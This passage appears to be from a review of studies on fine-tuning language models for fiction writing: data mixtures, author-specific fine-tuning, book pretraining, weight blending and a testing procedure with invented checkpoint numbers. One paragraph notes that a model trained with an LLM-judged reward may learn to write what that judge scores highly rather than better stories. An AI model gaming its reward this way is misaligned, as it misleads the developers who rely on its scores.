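Only the last mixture, with about twelve general examples for each creative one, beat the baseline in Chinese. With 204 requests, the 95 per cent range for its win rate is about 56 to 69 per cent, all above 50, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Just 2,000 general examples were enough to almost stop the model from answering in the wrong language, but it needed many more to write good prose.

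One to twelve was the most diluted mixture tested, so one to twenty might work better, although the paper describes one to twelve as the ratio needed for the best performance. The amount of training also rose with the amount of general data, from about 156 updates to 2,031. The general examples included answers from a strong reasoning model, which may have improved the writing by themselves. The judges never compared the fine-tuned models with the original Qwen model, so we can't tell from the 35.8 per cent whether training on creative examples alone made Qwen worse. It may have been no worse than before while the baseline improved.

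Comparing the last mixture with the baseline avoids most of these problems. Both models trained on the same 20,000 general examples, and one also trained on 1,665 creative ones, so the comparison is a fixed-text test for fine-tuning. The creative examples clearly helped in Chinese.

The creative data didn't help in English, but it may not have done any harm either, since a win rate of 46.5 per cent is close enough to 50 that the two models may be equally good. The gap between the two languages is 16 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 89. A team that wants better English stories should therefore collect English fiction.

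The researchers believe that the written-out reasoning gives stories their logic, while general data keeps the language natural. This fits the judges' impressions that the stories were well structured but stilted without general data, and fluent but disjointed without creative data. But the researchers didn't train a model on the creative texts without the reasoning, so the texts alone might have produced the same gain.

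The baseline used the most varied vocabulary in Chinese but still lost to the best mixture, so counting vocabulary would have given the wrong answer.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Models fine-tuned on published books can produce writing that convinces even trained writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared AI models with 28 writers, nearly all of whom had completed or were taking a master's degree in creative writing. For each task, the writers and models wrote a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Ottessa Moshfegh or Kazuo Ishiguro, from a detailed description of what should happen in it.

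The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers, including 20 excerpts from the author's work. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to reproduce the passage from the description.

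The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 131 college-educated readers recruited online. They didn't know which passages came from AI. The table shows how often the majority preferred the AI passage:

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, on quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Other readers, on quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Writers, on closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
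| Other readers, on closeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning reversed the writers' preference, possibly because it removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had made the AI passages recognizable. A team that relied on ordinary readers would have seen a much smaller improvement in quality. The ordinary readers also agreed with one another much less than the writers did.

The prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. With 90 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the writers' 62.2 per cent is about 52 to 72 per cent. The human passages were also imitations, and some of the writers might have done better in their own voice. The plot was given in the task, so the result is little evidence of whether a fine-tuned model can invent a good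 story.

Still, it is strong evidence that a finished assistant can write much better prose than it does by default. It also suggests a simple way to protect other abilities, which is to keep the fine-tuned writing model separate from the assistant people use for programming. The books were copyrighted, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon do not advocate training on such books, so a company would need to resolve the legal questions first.

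### Training on large collections of books

In *Weaver*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a family of models that the company AIWaves specialised for writing, with 1.8 to 34 billion parameters. They continued the pretraining of existing open models on 18 to 50 billion tokens, using equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction and four times as much Chinese as English. They intended to trade some ability in mathematics and coding for better writing.

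Forty-four professional Chinese writers and editors compared the largest model with its rivals. In fiction it scored 1,657 on the Elo scale used in chess, against 1,508 for GPT-4, a gap that corresponds to winning about 70 per cent of the time. The rival models are now very old. Wang and colleagues report no other ratio of fiction to non-fiction, so the result doesn't show that equal parts are best. Their user study involved only five writers, and they report the resulting gain in speed as 47 per cent in one place and roughly threefold in another.

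Wang and colleagues' preference data may be more useful today than their ratio. Most preference training compares two answers written by a model. They instead used a good human text as the preferred answer and had a GPT model rewrite it to break one rule, such as keeping a consistent point of view. Professional writers and editors supplied more than 200 of these rules. A team whose model starts writing uniform stories during preference training could try such pairs, although the reported results don't separate the effect of the pairs from that of the other training.

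#### Learning to plan and write a whole book

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) at Pageshift Entertainment trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books. Other models summarised each book's scenes, chapters and plot. The new model learned to work in reverse, from a request to a plan and then to the author's text. The plans make up 39 per cent of the 649 million tokens.

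The researchers chose a base model because they thought assistant training would interfere with writing fiction. That training teaches a model to be honest and clear up confusion, but a novelist has to write characters who lie and leave some questions unanswered.

They tested the first chapters on seven measures, such as whether a character responds to a blocked goal. Their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It passed the test for leaving the central mystery unresolved 32.2 per cent of the time, while each rival passed less than 8 per cent of the time. Claude was better at keeping a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and controlling the point of view.

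These results show a real difference in behaviour, but not necessarily better books, because a chapter can leave its mystery unsolved and still be dull. Language models extracted information from each chapter, and fixed rules turned it into a score. No human readers were involved in this comparison.

The model often failed to follow its own plans. Agreement between a chapter and its plan fell from 73.1 per cent in the first chapter to 50.8 per cent in the last one tested. For original fiction, the short preview of the book matched the user's request at 93.7 per cent, but the full plan matched the preview at only 54.2 per cent. The story could therefore gradually move away from what the user asked for.

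After being fine-tuned only on books and their plans, the model still solved roughly half of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The researchers had not expected this, and suspect the base model had already seen instructions and answers in its training data. Next time they want to start from a model that has seen less of that data, though a team that needs a good all-round assistant would want one that has seen more.

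#### Adding books and then restoring the assistant

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) measured what went wrong at each step of their experiment. They continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on passages from 150 books. The passages totalled 18 million tokens, about 0.0003 per cent of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3.

They trained the base models, which meant that the results lacked the assistant's ability to follow instructions. To restore it, they calculated how post-training had changed each weight and added back part of that change:

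**new weights = base weights after the books + s × (assistant weights − original base weights)**

At *s* = 0, the model has learned from the books but has no post-training. At *s* = 1, it gets all of the post-training back. At higher values, the stories were more complete and followed the request better, but they were less varied. The researchers chose *s* = 0.6.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote ten stories for each prompt and earned a reward for good basic quality and for differences in genre, tone, style and names. It could earn the reward for variety only if the story was good enough. The results for Llama, averaged over 100 test prompts, were:

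| Measure | Original assistant | After the books | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stories | 72.6% | 11.1% | 98.5% |
| Stories that follow the prompt | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Share of genres, tones and styles used in ten stories | 45.2% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| Average difference in meaning between stories (human = 0.297) | 0.125 | 0.174 | 0.226 |

The books made the stories more varied but left almost none of them complete. This may be because the researchers cut the books into passages of 500 to 800 tokens, most of which must have stopped in the middle of a story. The models also had only 700 tokens for each answer, so a slow opening left no room for an ending. Training on complete short stories might avoid much of the damage.

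Reinforcement learning repaired it and also made the stories more varied. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make prose more uniform; its effect depends on what the reward measures. The books mattered too, since applying the same rewards directly to the original assistant raised coverage of genres, tones and styles to only 47.8 per cent.

A language model judged most of these qualities, both for the rewards and in the final test, so the trained model may have learned to produce writing that this judge scores highly. Human ratings ease this concern somewhat. Three evaluators gave the final model 4.02 out of 5 for quality and 3.87 for variety, compared with 4.01 and 2.82 for a rival method, but they did not rate the original assistant.

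### What each repair cost

| Repair | General data | Tests outside writing | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Non-fiction, equal to the fiction | None reported | Some mathematics and coding, by design; amount unknown |
| *COIG-Writer* | 20,000 examples in the best mixture | None reported | No clear loss in English writing; other abilities unknown |
| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | None described | None reported | Unknown |
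| Zierstek and colleagues | None | School mathematics, about 50% afterwards | Poor agreement with plans; change in mathematics unknown |
| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | None; part of the post-training added back | None reported | Complete endings, until reinforcement learning restored them |

None of these studies measured programming both before and after the repair, and a single mathematics score from after training can't show a loss. A team that uses a ratio from this table therefore can't assume that its assistant will program as well as before.

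### A procedure for adding fiction

The team with the programming assistant can use these results to choose where to start, and then rely on its own tests.

1. **Prepare both kinds of data.** Collect a few thousand complete stories or self-contained passages by good writers, in the language that needs improvement, and write a plausible request for each. For the general data, sample from the assistant's existing fine-tuning examples, including programming, mathematics, conversation and refusals.

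2. **Start with one fiction example to twelve general ones.** Also try one to six and one to twenty-four, because nobody has shown that twelve is the best number. Check the ratio in tokens as well. Train one more model on general data alone for the same number of updates, to separate the effect of the fiction from that of extra training.

3. **Set the limits before training.** Run the programming and mathematics tests on the current assistant, and repeat them to see how much the scores vary by chance. Then decide how large a fall would be unacceptable.

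4. **Test both domains at every checkpoint.** Have experienced readers compare batches of stories blind, and check that the stories have endings and follow the request. Repeat the programming and mathematics tests. Include some safety questions, both on their own and inside prompts that resemble the new training data.

5. **Stop when either domain falls.** Go back to the last checkpoint at which both were acceptable.

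Suppose the current assistant passes 71 per cent of the programming tests, and the team will accept a fall of 2 points. With these invented results, it should keep the model from update 1,500:

| Updates | Stories preferred to the current assistant's | Programming tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 53% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 71% |
| 1,500 | 61% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 62% | 67% |

The last 500 updates gain 1 point in fiction, which could easily be chance, and lose 3 in programming.

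If programming performance falls before the stories improve, the team can add more programming examples to the general data or lower the learning rate, which makes each update smaller. It can also blend the old and new weights, as Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did, and test several proportions. If none of this works, the team can run two models and send requests for fiction to the one trained on books. This costs more to operate but leaves the programming model unchanged.
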